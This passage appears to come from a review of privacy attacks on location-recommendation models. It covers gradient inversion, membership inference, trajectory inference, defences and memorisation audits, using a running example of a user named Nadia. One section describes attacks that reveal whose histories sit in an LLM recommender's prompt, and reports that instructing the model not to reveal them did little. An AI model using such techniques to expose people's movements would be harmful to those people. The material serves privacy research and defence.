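Poorly matched data also makes the results less reliable. The survey by He and colleagues warns that differences between the shadow recommender and the real one can distort the attacker's estimates. In the worked example, if the shadow models gave an "out" average of 0.5 instead of 1.0, the ratio for a score of 1.8 would rise from 3.3 to 27, making the attacker far too confident.

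### How often an accusation is right

Testing equal numbers of members and non-members is a sensible way to compare attacks, but it is misleading about how an attack would perform in a search for visits, where members are much rarer. The users and places in the Foursquare data make about 4.9 million possible pairs, and the training portion held roughly 51,000 check-ins. At most about 1% of the pairs were therefore members, and fewer if anyone returned to the same place.

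Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 random pairs, of which 100 are members, using an attack with a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The attack flags 20 of the 100 members and 990 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 2% of the 1,010 flagged pairs are members. If the attacker tested equal numbers of members and non-members, 67% of the flagged pairs would be members.

Reducing false positives would help much more than catching more members. At a false-positive rate of 10%, an attack that found all 100 members would still be wrong in 91% of its accusations. The strict threshold in the worked example, which catches 14% of members with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would produce about 14 correct accusations and 10 wrong ones.

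The calculation is little comfort to Nadia if someone already has a specific suspicion. An ex-partner who has seen her near the clinic might think there is a 50% chance that she is a patient there and wasn't just passing. A likelihood ratio of 3.3 would raise that to 77%. For a pair picked at random, with a 1% chance of being a member, the same ratio would raise it only to about 3%. Wrong accusations can also do harm, for instance if an insurer acts on a visit that never took place.

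### Newer attacks on recommenders

Research on recommenders in general has since found a flaw in how many of these attacks were tested. *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that earlier studies often treated everyone with a history as a member and used new users as non-members. An attack can pass such a test by separating users with a history from users without one, even if it detects nothing about the training data. In a location app, many non-members will have a history, because people keep checking in after the developer has trained the model. Cai and colleagues largely avoided this problem by holding back random trips rather than random people, so most of the non-member trips should belong to users who had other trips in the training data.

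Some newer models generate whole trips instead of scoring the next place, so they need a different test. *M-STAR* (2025), a generator of synthetic trajectories, includes one that doesn't use confidence scores. For each generated trip, the test finds the most similar real trip in the training data and the most similar one outside it. It then trains classifiers to tell these real trips apart, using features such as how far their start and end points are from those of the generated trip. If the classifiers succeed, the generator is staying too close to its training data. The test is practical for a developer, but an outsider would struggle to run it because it requires real trips already labelled as members or non-members of the training data.

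A developer can also turn a general-purpose language model into a recommender by putting a few users' histories and recommendations in its prompt, as examples to follow when serving other people. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks that reveal whether a given person is among the examples. Neither requires confidence scores or trained shadow models.

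In the first attack, the attacker makes an ordinary request for recommendations based on the target's history. If the answer repeats many of the system's earlier recommendations to the target, the attacker concludes that the target's data is in the prompt. In the second, the attacker replaces part of the history with unrelated items. The recommendations tend to stay much the same if the target's real history is in the prompt, and change with the altered history if it isn't. Replacing more items did not always help, possibly because the altered history then influenced the model more than the example in the prompt did.

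He and colleagues found both attacks effective on open-weight language models with prompts of up to ten examples. Telling the model not to reveal its examples, or having a second model screen its answers, helped in only a few cases. They used data on films, books and beauty products. They chose the thresholds that worked best in those same experiments, so a real attacker would probably do somewhat worse.

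A travel assistant built this way could have the same weakness. An attacker might submit Nadia's Tuesday with the gym and café swapped for a distant museum and a beach, and still be recommended the pharmacy near her clinic. But the attack only works for someone who already knows her history and her earlier recommendations. That person would learn that the company had put her movements in a prompt that serves other customers. This could matter a great deal in a complaint to a regulator, but a stalker would learn nothing new about where she goes.

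## Does keeping location histories on users' devices prevent leaks?

Keeping check-ins on users' phones stops a company from collecting them directly, but the company can still learn a lot about the check-ins. To train a good model together, phones have to send out information computed from the check-ins, and attackers in laboratory tests have used that information to work out where people had been. A phone that trained a model only for its owner and shared nothing would avoid these attacks, but few people have enough check-ins to train a good model alone.

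### What leaves the phone

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to a selection of phones and averages the results they send back into a new model. *PREFER* (2021), an early federated POI recommender, aimed to avoid uploading check-ins and to keep recommendations fast in crowded places where the network is slow.

*SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on federated learning, describes two ways for a phone to contribute to training. In the simpler one, the phone computes a single gradient from all its data and sends it to the server. In federated averaging, the phone trains the model in small batches, often going through its data several times, and sends back the updated model. If Nadia's phone holds 300 check-ins and goes through them five times in batches of 30, it takes 50 training steps. The server can subtract the model it sent from the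 one it gets back, but this shows only the combined effect of all 50 steps.

In decentralised systems, phones exchange what they have learned with the phones of similar users, and the server only supplies a starting model and groups the users. In one such system, DCLR, phones share their models. *Model-Agnostic Decentralized Collaborative Learning for On-Device POI Recommendation* (2023) presents another, MAC, in which phones share only predictions. Every phone runs its model on the same public set of anonymous check-in sequences and sends its scores to the others, so phones with different kinds of model can still learn from each other.

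| System | What leaves the phone | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, one step per round | A gradient | The server |
| Federated averaging | An updated model | The server |
| DCLR | A personal model | Other users in the group |
| MAC | Predictions on public sequences | Similar users |

### A "privacy-preserving" design without a privacy test

Papers often call systems privacy-preserving simply because the check-ins stay on the phone. *Can We Predict Your Next Move Without Breaking Your Privacy?* (Soni, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example, FLLL3M, which combines federated learning with a large language model. FLLL3M turns each visit into an embedding, a list of 128 learned numbers that represents the place and time. The phone multiplies every number in one visit's embedding by every number in the next visit's, producing a grid of 16,384 products. It adds random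 noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each product and sends the grid to the server. The server averages the grids from all users and feeds the result into the language model.

Soni and colleagues describe the noisy grid as "encrypted", but anyone who receives it can read it without a key and try to work out what the noise hides. The server could do this if it knew the embeddings, as it probably would if all the phones used the same ones. It would compare Nadia's grid with the grid for every possible pair of visits. If each embedding has length 1, the correct pair scores 1, and the noise shifts the score by only about 0.1. With embeddings of length 0.3, the correct pair would score 0.09, and the noise would mostly hide it.

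The protection therefore depends on the length of the embeddings. The design doesn't limit that length, so the noise gives no differential privacy guarantee. Soni and colleagues don't report an ε or test any attacks. The accuracy is also unclear, because the abstract gives a top-1 accuracy of 10.4% on data from the check-in app Brightkite and the results table gives 52.5%.

### Recovering a location from a gradient

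A gradient can give away the data behind it. Take a toy model that predicts how far east of the city centre someone will go next, using the formula wx + b, where x is their current position in kilometres. Nadia is at x = 3 and goes next to y = 5. With w = 1 and b = 0, the model predicts 3, so its error is −2. If training minimises the squared error, the gradient has two parts:

$$g_w = 2x(wx + b - y) = -12, \qquad g_b = 2(wx + b - y) = -4$$

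The server has w and b, so it can work out both positions from the two gradient values it receives, even though the phone never sends the positions themselves. Dividing −12 by −4 gives x = 3, and putting that back into the second equation gives y = 5.

An attacker can rarely solve for the positions this directly in a large network, so they instead adjust made-up positions until the resulting gradient matches the real one. In the toy example, a guess of x = 2.5 and y = 4.5 gives a gradient of (−10, −4), which is a distance of 2 from the real one. Changing the guess to (3, 5) reduces that distance to zero.

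Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, adapted this search to movement data. Their attack, ST-GIA, assumes a server that runs the training honestly but studies what it receives. It adds three things to the basic search:

- **A better starting guess.** After the first round, the attacker starts from the location recovered in the previous round, since people seldom move far in a few minutes.
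- **A map.** Whenever the search lands off the road network, the attacker moves the guess to the nearest point on a road.
- **Averaging.** Phones train on the same check-in in several rounds, so the attacker gets several estimates of it and averages them.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues had already recovered vehicle trajectories from gradients in *Enhancing Trajectory Recovery from Gradients via Mobility Prior* (2022) when Zheng and colleagues presented ST-GIA as the first attack of its kind on movement data. The earlier attack used speed limits to rule out implausible routes and a second network to judge whether a recovered route had a realistic shape. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also noticed that the early points of a trajectory are harder to recover because they have less influence on the gradient.

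### How close the reconstructions came

Zheng and colleagues tested ST-GIA on 100 users from each of three datasets: New York buses, Foursquare check-ins from Tokyo, and Gowalla. They counted an attack as successful if the recovered location was within 500 metres of the true one. The table compares ST-GIA with DLG, the original gradient inversion attack from 2019.

| Success rate | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 30 | Round 50 |
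|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York buses, ST-GIA | 89.5% | 82.5% | 70.9% | 42.5% |
| New York buses, DLG | 78.1% | 68.7% | 46.4% | 26.9% |
| Gowalla, ST-GIA | 56.2% | 53.1% | 25.0% | 18.7% |
| Gowalla, DLG | 28.1% | 25.2% | 17.3% | 15.3% |

The attacks became less effective as training went on, because a model that already predicts well has less to learn from each check-in, so its gradients contain less information. This does little to protect older check-ins, since a server that keeps every update can attack the updates from the first round.

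The Gowalla results are more relevant to Nadia than the bus results, since bus routes are public and follow a small set of roads. A 500-metre radius is also generous, covering about 0.8 square kilometres. In a city centre, that could include her gym, café and clinic, but an attacker who knows which places the app covers could narrow down the possibilities.

A follow-up paper, *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024), added a language model to improve the attack in later rounds. The attacker gives GPT-3.5 the locations recovered so far, asks for five likely next ones, and replaces the location found by the gradient search with the nearest of the five. The attacker then discards reconstructions that differ sharply from the rest and averages the most similar ones. This version, ST-GIA+, performed the same as the original in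 the first round, when there was no history to put in the prompt. By round 50, it had reduced the average error from 1,563 to 959 metres on the bus data and from 1,693 to 1,247 metres on Gowalla.

GPT-4o did no better than GPT-3.5, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to prompts written for the older model. The source of the predictions mattered more. DeepMove was more useful when trained on the same bus data as the target than when trained on data from a phone app.

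The two papers report inconsistent results for the first round. The follow-up reports an average error of 22 metres for ST-GIA on Gowalla. If that were the average over all locations, at most 4.4% of them could be more than 500 metres out, but the first paper reports that 43.8% were. The follow-up may have used an easier setup or left failed attacks out of the average. The downward trend over the rounds appears in both papers and is more reliable than the exact distances.

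### Would it work in a real system?

Researchers disagree about how much gradient inversion matters in practice. Du and colleagues call it "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They found that it works only early in training, that taking several training steps on the phone makes it much harder, and that simple processing such as rounding the gradients can defeat it with little loss of accuracy. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reached similar conclusions about attacks by an honest server on image models. Their bound on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the batch size.

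In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, however, Fan, Wang and colleagues try to reconstruct data in realistic federated settings. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers have extended the attacks to large batches and to information that builds up over many rounds.

Most of this evidence comes from images, and locations may be easier to recover. Du and colleagues found that attacks work less well as the data gets larger. A small colour photo contains thousands of numbers, but a check-in may have only a latitude, a longitude and a time. However, ST-GIA as published works from the gradient of a single training step, which is the easiest case for an attacker. Neither of Zheng and colleagues' papers shows how much the success rate would fall if each phone took 50 steps before sending anything.

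Extra training steps may offer less protection against an attacker who checks which places' rows of numbers have changed, because the steps mix the changes together but don't necessarily hide which rows changed.

Some recommenders keep each user's learned parameters on the phone and share only the rest of the model. In *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that this made existing attacks inaccurate, then developed a new attack designed to work despite it.

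### Adding more noise in riskier rounds

Zheng and colleagues also propose a defence that changes the locations before the phone trains on them. The user chooses a set of places, such as everywhere on a university campus, and the phone replaces each true location x with a place c from the set. The probability of choosing c falls with its distance from x:

$$\Pr[c \mid x] = \frac{e^{-\varepsilon_t\, d(x,c)/2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\varepsilon_t\, d(x,c')/2}}$$

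Suppose Nadia is at the clinic and her set also includes a pharmacy one kilometre away and a café two kilometres away. If ε for this round is 1 per kilometre, the phone trains on the clinic with probability 51%, the pharmacy with 31% and the café with 19%.

The defence divides a total ε between the rounds and aims to add more noise when attacks are more likely to succeed. Each round uses a fraction e^(−γ) of the remaining ε, where γ measures the risk. But this rule can use up ε quickly. If γ is 1, each round uses 37% of the remainder, and only 1% of the total is left after ten rounds. A lower γ uses it up even faster. Unless γ is much larger in practice, the later rounds would get the most noise, even though Zheng and colleagues consider them the least risky.

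On the bus data, the defence cut ST-GIA's success rate to 9% at a total ε of 1, 23% at 10 and 48% at 50. With DP-SGD, the standard way to train with differential privacy, the rates were 6%, 23% and 51%. The same ε doesn't give the same privacy guarantee in both methods, because ε depends on distance only in the method by Zheng and colleagues. Comparing prediction accuracy at the same attack success rate is fairer, and Zheng and colleagues report that their method was the most accurate on that basis.

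The follow-up paper says that at equal ε the new defence generally leaves attackers' guesses further from the true location than the alternatives do, but its table shows the reverse for all three datasets and every value of ε. On the bus data at ε = 1, for example, the attacker's average error was 1,586 metres with the new defence and 4,960 metres with DP-SGD. The new defence may still balance privacy and accuracy well.

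### When the attacker is another user

In decentralised training, no central server sees every update, but other users receive a user's model or predictions instead. *Physical Trajectory Inference Attack and Defense in Decentralized POI Recommendation* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed how a recipient could work out which places that user has visited. Despite its name, the attack recovers a set of places but not their order or times.

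To test whether Nadia has been to the clinic, the attacker collects several anonymous check-in sequences that include the clinic, for example from datasets that location apps have published. Long and colleagues call these shadow sequences. They stand in for Nadia's history, which the attacker doesn't have, assuming that people who visit the same place tend to have other habits in common. If there are too few, the attacker can make some up by taking a sequence of categories, such as gym, café and clinic, and filling in real places no more than five kilometres apart.

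The attacker runs Nadia's model on these sequences and averages the internal numbers it produces. A classifier, a small neural network trained using a shadow model built from public data, then predicts from the average whether she has visited the place. The method detects traces of the clinic in the numbers for other places on the same trips, as well as in the clinic's own embedding.

Checking every place in a city would be slow, so the attacker first narrows the search. All the phones start with embeddings drawn from the same distribution, and training changes the embeddings of places in the user's history. Long and colleagues divided each city into five regions and measured how far training had moved the embeddings in each. They ranked the regions from most to least movement, kept those before the point where the distance levelled off, and ran the classifier only on places in those regions.

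In MAC, the attacker sees only Nadia's predictions, so they first train an imitation model to give the same predictions on the public sequences, and then attack that model.

Long and colleagues tested the attack on Foursquare and Weeplace check-ins from New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, giving the attacker 15% of the sequences as prior knowledge. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged places that the user had visited) with recall (the share of visited places that the attack flagged). An F1 of 0.61 could mean that both were 61%.

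| Attack F1 | Foursquare | Weeplace |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Earlier attack, models shared | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| New attack, models shared | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Earlier attack, predictions shared | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| New attack, predictions shared | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Sharing predictions instead of models therefore helped only a little. The earlier attack, designed for online shopping, uses only changes in a place's own embedding, which probably explains much of the gap between the two attacks.

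As with the extraction attacks, random guessing is a weak baseline. Long and colleagues don't report how well an attacker would do by guessing the most popular places in Nadia's part of town.

### Does adding noise to shared models fail?

Long and colleagues conclude that local differential privacy, in which each phone adds noise before sharing anything, is ineffective unless the noise is strong enough to ruin the recommendations. Their results are less clear than this conclusion suggests. The table shows the attack's F1 score and the recommender's hit ratio at 10, which is measured against 200 nearby places. Random guessing would give a hit ratio of about 5%.

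| What phones share | Dataset | Attack F1: no noise | Attack F1: noise 0.01 | Hit ratio: no noise | Hit ratio: noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Foursquare | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.430 | 0.291 |
| Models | Weeplace | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.466 | 0.424 |
| Predictions | Foursquare | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.432 | 0.419 |
| Predictions | Weeplace | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.484 | 0.434 |

On the Foursquare dataset, when phones shared predictions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut the attack's F1 score by 44% and the recommender's hit ratio by only 3%. This is a good trade-off, and it left the new attack about as weak as the earlier attack was without noise. The trade-off was worse when phones shared models. On Foursquare, the same noise cut the hit ratio by about a third, and even noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 reduced it from 0.430 to 0.385 while barely affecting the attack.

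This is also doubtful as a test of differential privacy. A differential privacy guarantee requires a limit on how much one person's data can change what the phone sends, which developers usually set by clipping large values before adding noise. The published defence adds noise without clipping and has no stated ε. Noise of 0.01 hides the effect of Nadia's clinic visits well if they change a parameter by 0.001, but hardly at all if they change it by 1.

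The protection could also be weaker than it appears in the table. Long and colleagues don't report retraining the classifier on noisy models, and in the earlier experiments on headcounts, attackers who trained on noisy data regained much of their success. An attacker who receives Nadia's model repeatedly could also average the copies. If the model has stopped changing and the phone adds fresh noise each time, averaging 100 copies cuts the noise to a tenth.

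### Training the model to hide chosen places

Long and colleagues' own defence protects only places the user marks as sensitive. Nadia's phone trains its recommender alongside a copy of the attack. The recommender is penalised for wrong predictions, as usual, and also when the attack rates the clinic as more or less likely to have been visited than five unrelated places. The phone then retrains the attack on the updated recommender and repeats the process until neither improves. It shares its model or predictions only after this training ends.

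As a comparison, they tried resetting the embeddings of sensitive places to their starting values. This leaves traces in the embeddings of other places on the same trips, and it removes information that the recommender needs. With ten sensitive places per user, the results were:

| What phones share | Dataset | Attack F1: reset | Attack F1: trained to hide | Hit ratio: no defence | Hit ratio: reset | Hit ratio: trained to hide |
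|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Foursquare | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.430 | 0.330 | 0.408 |
| Models | Weeplace | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.466 | 0.382 | 0.431 |
| Predictions | Foursquare | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.432 | 0.348 | 0.419 |
| Predictions | Weeplace | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.484 | 0.372 | 0.457 |

Training the recommender to hide places worked clearly better than resetting them, but it lowered the hit ratio by 3% to 8%. With 20 places, the hit ratio fell by 15% to 19%.

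The F1 of 0.15 isn't directly comparable with the 0.30 achieved with noise, because the 0.30 covers all the places in the regions searched, while the 0.15 covers only the ten sensitive places. Long and colleagues chose these ten at random, with a preference for less popular places. They don't report how well the attack finds the same ten places when there is no defence.

The defence was also tested against the same kind of attack it was trained to resist. A different attack might find traces that the phone was not trained to remove, whereas a proper differential privacy guarantee would protect against both.

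### Hiding individual updates

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a server compute the sum of many phones' updates without seeing any individual update. It should make ST-GIA much harder, because the server would have to separate one person's locations from everyone else's.

Keeping location histories on users' devices offers less protection if the server tampers with the model. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) presents an attack on classification models in which the server alters the model's parameters so that the updates reveal the training data exactly, however large the batch. With secure aggregation, the server could still recover all the data over enough rounds, but it might not be able to link the data to individual users. However, a recovered trajectory that starts at Nadia's home and ends at her workplace could still identify her without her name. The only robust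 defence the paper identifies is local differential privacy.

Phones can also check the model before training it. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical test that flags suspicious parameters, and argues that with such checks these attacks are not a serious threat in practice. But a check on parameters might miss RAIFLE, an attack described in Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025 RAIFLE Reconstruction Attacks on Interaction-Based Federated Learning* (2025). In RAIFLE, the server manipulates the features of the items it shows users to make their choices easier to reconstruct. In tests on federated recommenders, it was much more powerful than ordinary gradient inversion. A location app that supplies place descriptions might be able to do something similar.

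Secure aggregation has another weakness in decentralised systems, where each phone receives a combined update from its own neighbours. Suppose one phone receives the sum of updates from Nadia, Omar and Priya, and another receives the sum from Omar and Priya only. If the two phones share their sums, they can subtract one from the other to get Nadia's update.

*When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that colluding neighbours can succeed in much less obvious cases, even when they don't know how the system weighted each person's contribution. In sparse networks, Yu and colleagues used methods from cryptography to recover individual updates from the combined ones, then used these to reconstruct training data. The attackers follow the system's rules throughout, so checking for altered models would not expose them. The tests covered images, text and tables, but not location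 histories.

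## How much do these models memorise, and whose movements are most exposed?

Next-location models seem to memorise a lot about the people in their training data, but the best available measurements don't fully separate memorisation from predictability. In the largest study, an audit by Kouam and colleagues (accepted at the security conference CCS for 2026), 89% of training trajectories in the Japanese dataset ranked in the top tenth when compared with realistic alternatives the model had never seen. People with regular routines appeared most exposed in that audit, but other attacks work best on people who visit unusual places or have few records.

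### The canary test

One common way to measure memorisation in a language model is to plant a secret, known as a canary, in the training data and look for it after training. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. It then compared the probability the model gave that sentence with the probability it gave the same sentence ending in every other nine-digit number. The canary ranked first among the billion possible sentences and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

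They convert the rank into a score called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

Here |R| is the number of alternatives. Exposure measures, in bits, how much the model helps someone guess the secret. A secret ranked first among a billion alternatives has an exposure of about 30 bits, while a typical number that nobody planted has 1 bit. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Even a canary planted 10,000 times reached only 10 bits, far too few for their attack to extract it.

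The test fits mobility data poorly, partly because the visits that improve accuracy are also the sensitive ones. Every trajectory belongs to a real person, so one score for a planted secret is little help in identifying who is at risk. The alternatives are also hard to choose. A random list of places would have Nadia crossing the city every half-hour, and any reasonable model would give that a low probability whether or not it had memorised her real movements.

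Kouam and colleagues ran a canary test by planting one random trajectory in each model's training data and ranking it against 10,000 others. The canary scored far above most real trajectories in some models and near the bottom of their range in another. They conclude that the test measures something different from the memorisation of real people's movements. That is plausible, but one canary per model is weak evidence. The scales also differ, since a canary ranked against 10,000 alternatives can score up to 13.3 bits, while a real trajectory ranked against 100 can score at most 6.6.

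### Comparing a person with look-alikes

The audit uses three-day trajectories with one place for each half-hour, or 144 places per trajectory. It tests for three kinds of memorisation, each with its own set of alternatives.

Kouam and colleagues test for memorised locations by comparing Nadia's trajectory with those of people who move in the same way somewhere else. If she stays home all night, goes a kilometre north-east at seven and returns at six, these people do much the same from other homes. To test for memorised home-work pairs, they compare her trajectory with those of people who live near her and travel about as far during the day, or who work near her and commute a similar distance. For short segments, they alter four hours of her own trajectory by swapping in her movements from the same hours on another day, shuffling the places, or repeating one place throughout.

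For the first two tests, they sorted the trajectories into 2,000 clusters of similar behaviour. They trained each model on the most central trajectory from each cluster and used the rest of the cluster as alternatives. If a cluster had fewer than 100 alternatives, they added some from neighbouring clusters, so the sets ranged from 100 to 144,891 trajectories. For segments, they made 300 altered versions of each training trajectory.

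They then rank Nadia's real trajectory against the alternatives by probability and calculate three scores. The first is exposure, as in the canary test. The second is preference, which is the rank divided by the number of alternatives:

| Rank of the real trajectory | Alternatives | Exposure (bits) | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 128 | 7 | 0.008 |
| 64 | 128 | 1 | 0.5 |

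Ranking first gives an exposure of 10 bits among 1,024 alternatives but only 7 among 128, which makes exposure awkward for comparing people with different numbers of alternatives. On the preference scale, both results are close to zero. Using preference instead mainly changes the presentation, because exposure equals −log₂(preference) and the two scores contain the same information.

The third score, magnitude, measures the size of the gap:

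$$\text{magnitude}(T) = L(T) - \text{average of } L(T') \text{ over the alternatives } T'$$

L is the negative of the log-perplexity used in the route attack, so a higher value means a more probable trajectory. If Nadia's trajectory has an L of −1.0 and her look-alikes average −1.8, the magnitude is 0.8.

### Results for a simple model

The main results come from a plain LSTM that takes the previous 24 hours of location data as input. If a model had memorised nothing, about 10% of its training trajectories should rank in the top tenth.

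| | Shenzhen | Shanghai | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of records | Calls and texts | Mobile data connections | GPS from a phone app |
| People | 78,591 | 6,132 | 99,610 |
| Places | 965 | 2,939 | 30,785 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 89.7% | 73.2% | 18.2% |
| Training trajectories in the top tenth | 67% | 21.8% | 88.9% |
| Median exposure (bits) | 4.19 | 1.79 | 5.64 |

The Shanghai result is only about twice what chance would give, and its median exposure corresponds to a preference of 0.29. Most of the Shanghai trajectories (87%) still had a positive magnitude, probably because a few very improbable look-alikes can lower the average enough for an unremarkable trajectory to beat it. The ranks are therefore a better measure of memorisation than the magnitudes.

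Accuracy in Shenzhen is much higher than for the check-in models in earlier sections, partly because people are usually in the same place half an hour later. Kouam and colleagues also filled gaps at night and during working hours with each person's inferred home and workplace. The Shenzhen trajectories contain about 57 million half-hour slots, but the original dataset had only 38 million records, so at least a third of the slots had no recorded location. Filling the gaps probably made people look more regular than they were. The leak still matters, because a correctly inferred home is as sensitive as a recorded one.

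The same LSTM in Shenzhen memorised whole patterns of locations most strongly, with about 80% of trajectories having a preference below 0.2. Home-work pairs came next. Most segments had preferences between 0.6 and 1, so the altered versions were often more probable than the real one.

Short routines may still be exposed despite that last result. A trajectory that repeats one place for four hours is very predictable, so it may outrank the real one even if the model has memorised both. Shuffling the places makes the movements less plausible, and the real trajectories scored higher against shuffled versions. Exposure also tended to be higher when the altered hours were in the early morning or late evening, occasionally passing 5 bits, though this pattern was weak or absent in some other models.

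### Differences between models

Kouam and colleagues tested seven model variants. These are the Shenzhen results for memorised locations, in order of accuracy:

| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Mean exposure (bits) | Mean preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMove, attention over the past 48 hours | 92.7% | 2.49 | 0.28 |
| DeepMove, averaged history and user ID | 92.4% | 3.02 | 0.22 |
| Markov chain | 91.3% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
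| LSTM, 72-hour input | 90.0% | 4.57 | 0.07 |
| LSTM, 24-hour input | 89.7% | 4.31 | 0.10 |
| LSTPM | 86.5% | 2.31 | 0.32 |
| Graph-Flashback | 32.0% | 5.07 | 0.05 |

The most accurate model had one of the lowest memorisation scores, so a developer may not have to choose between accuracy and privacy when picking a design. The Markov chain scored in the middle.

Graph-Flashback, a graph-based model, had the highest score and by far the lowest accuracy. It describes each place with only 10 numbers, compared with 500 for the LSTMs, and Kouam and colleagues take its high score as a sign that small models memorise too. But it was also the only neural model trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, and its learning rate was at least 100 times that of the others. Any of these differences could have contributed to its score. Its average magnitude was 469, against 3 or less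 for every other model, but this average is hard to interpret because the standard deviation was more than twice as large as the average itself.

LSTPM had the lowest score, although it leaked far more favourite places than the other models in the extraction experiments by Cai and colleagues. Both results make sense if LSTPM relies mostly on the history it receives as input. It would then predict a look-alike's movements from the look-alike's own history almost as well as it predicts the training trajectories. But an attacker who can query the service under Nadia's ID benefits from her history whether it is stored in the model's parameters or in a database.

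### Does memorisation help an attacker?

Kouam and colleagues ran two extraction tests on the simple LSTM, using beam search with a width of five. In the first, the attacker knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day trajectory and tries to complete it. The score is the logarithm of the rank at which the true continuation appears. Trajectories with a higher magnitude tended to be easier to complete, though the pattern was less clear in Shenzhen.

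In the second test, the attacker knows only where the person lives. The attacker gives the model a made-up record of a night at that address, uses the model to predict the morning commute, and averages the rank of the person's real workplace over the working day. In Shanghai, people with more strongly memorised home-work pairs were easier to attack. In Shenzhen and Japan, the link between memorisation and attack success was much weaker, and in some cases it nearly disappeared.

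These tests show how the attacker's task varies with memorisation, but they don't measure how often the attacker would get the right workplace. Some link in the first test was also inevitable, because magnitude and the rank of the continuation both depend on the probabilities that one model gives to the same trajectory. If Nadia is very predictable, both scores will make her appear at risk, even if the model would have predicted her movements just as well without her data.

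### Memorised, or just easy to predict?

The comparison introduced earlier, between models trained with and without a person's data, would separate the two. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives the formal version, called counterfactual memorisation. In simplified notation:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{score on } x \mid x \text{ in training}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score on } x \mid x \text{ not in training}]$$

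Each term is an average over many models trained on different samples of the data. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on memorisation in language models, calls models trained without the example "the cleanest reference".

The audit compares different trajectories within one model, rather than the same trajectory across models trained with and without it. Suppose, as before, that Nadia's trajectory has an L of −1.0 and her look-alikes average −1.8. If a model trained without her data would have given her trajectory an L of −1.2, because many of her neighbours make the same commute, then only 0.2 of the 0.8 gap comes from her data. The other 0.6 comes from how predictable movement is where she lives.

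The audit's choice of training data could make this worse. Each training trajectory was the most central member of its cluster, so it was more typical than its look-alikes and may have been easier to predict even before the model trained on it. Checking this would take only one more model, trained on other members of the clusters, to see where the original trajectories rank. If 30% of them still ranked in the top tenth, the baseline would be 30% instead of 10%. *TRAP* uses a similar shortcut, training one model on each half of the data, though a single pair of models gives noisy results.

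The small training set matters too. The Japanese data covered about 15 places for every training trajectory, so many look-alikes probably included places that rarely or never appeared in the training data. The model would give those places very low probabilities, so the training trajectories would rank near the top almost automatically. This is still a leak, because the model's information about those places comes only from the people who went there. But a company that trained on all 300,000 trajectories would have data from several people on many of these places, so each person would probably stand out less.

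Experiments with language models support this. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained models on strings from artificial languages. With more training data, more strings passed a fixed threshold for how well the model could reproduce them, but memorisation fell when they compared the model's performance on each string with how well a model could predict it without training on it.

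Kouam and colleagues also report that memorisation harms accuracy, citing the model's poor predictions for the look-alikes of high-magnitude trajectories. This evidence doesn't support the claim, because magnitude is calculated by subtracting the look-alikes' average score, so poor predictions for them automatically raise it.

### Who is most exposed?

The audit groups people by how often they return to familiar places and how much they explore. In Shenzhen, 9.5% were "routiners", who kept to a few familiar places, 65.3% were "regulars" and 25.2% were "scouters", who often went somewhere new. The simple LSTM memorised routiners most, with most of their preferences below 0.1, and scouters least. In all three datasets, memorisation increased with the time people spent in one place and how often they returned to the same places.

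Kouam and colleagues add that people with highly unusual movements are also at risk, but their evidence for this is weaker. In Shenzhen, people who ranged over very small or very large areas scored higher than those in between, but the other datasets did not consistently show this. Kouam and colleagues also cite strong memorisation in Japan, where most people's movements were varied, but within each dataset, people with more varied movements scored lower.

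In *Preserving Privacy in Personalized Models for Distributed Mobile Services*, Atrey, Shenoy and Jensen (2021) found a similar pattern with a different attack. They trained a personal model for each of 100 students from campus WiFi records, then used its predictions to infer where the student had been earlier. When locations were recorded by building, the attack's success correlated strongly (0.80) with how well the model predicted the student's movements. When they were recorded by individual WiFi access point, the correlation was only 0.08. The number of places a student visited made little difference in either case.

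Cai and colleagues found that the people most at risk depended on the attack:

| Attack | Most exposed |
|---|---|
| Extracting the most visited place | No clear pattern |
| Extracting a route | People who visit few distinct places |
| Membership inference for a place | Places with few visitors or few check-ins nearby |
| Membership inference for a trip | People with few check-ins, few distinct places, or few or short trips; trips that cross few others |

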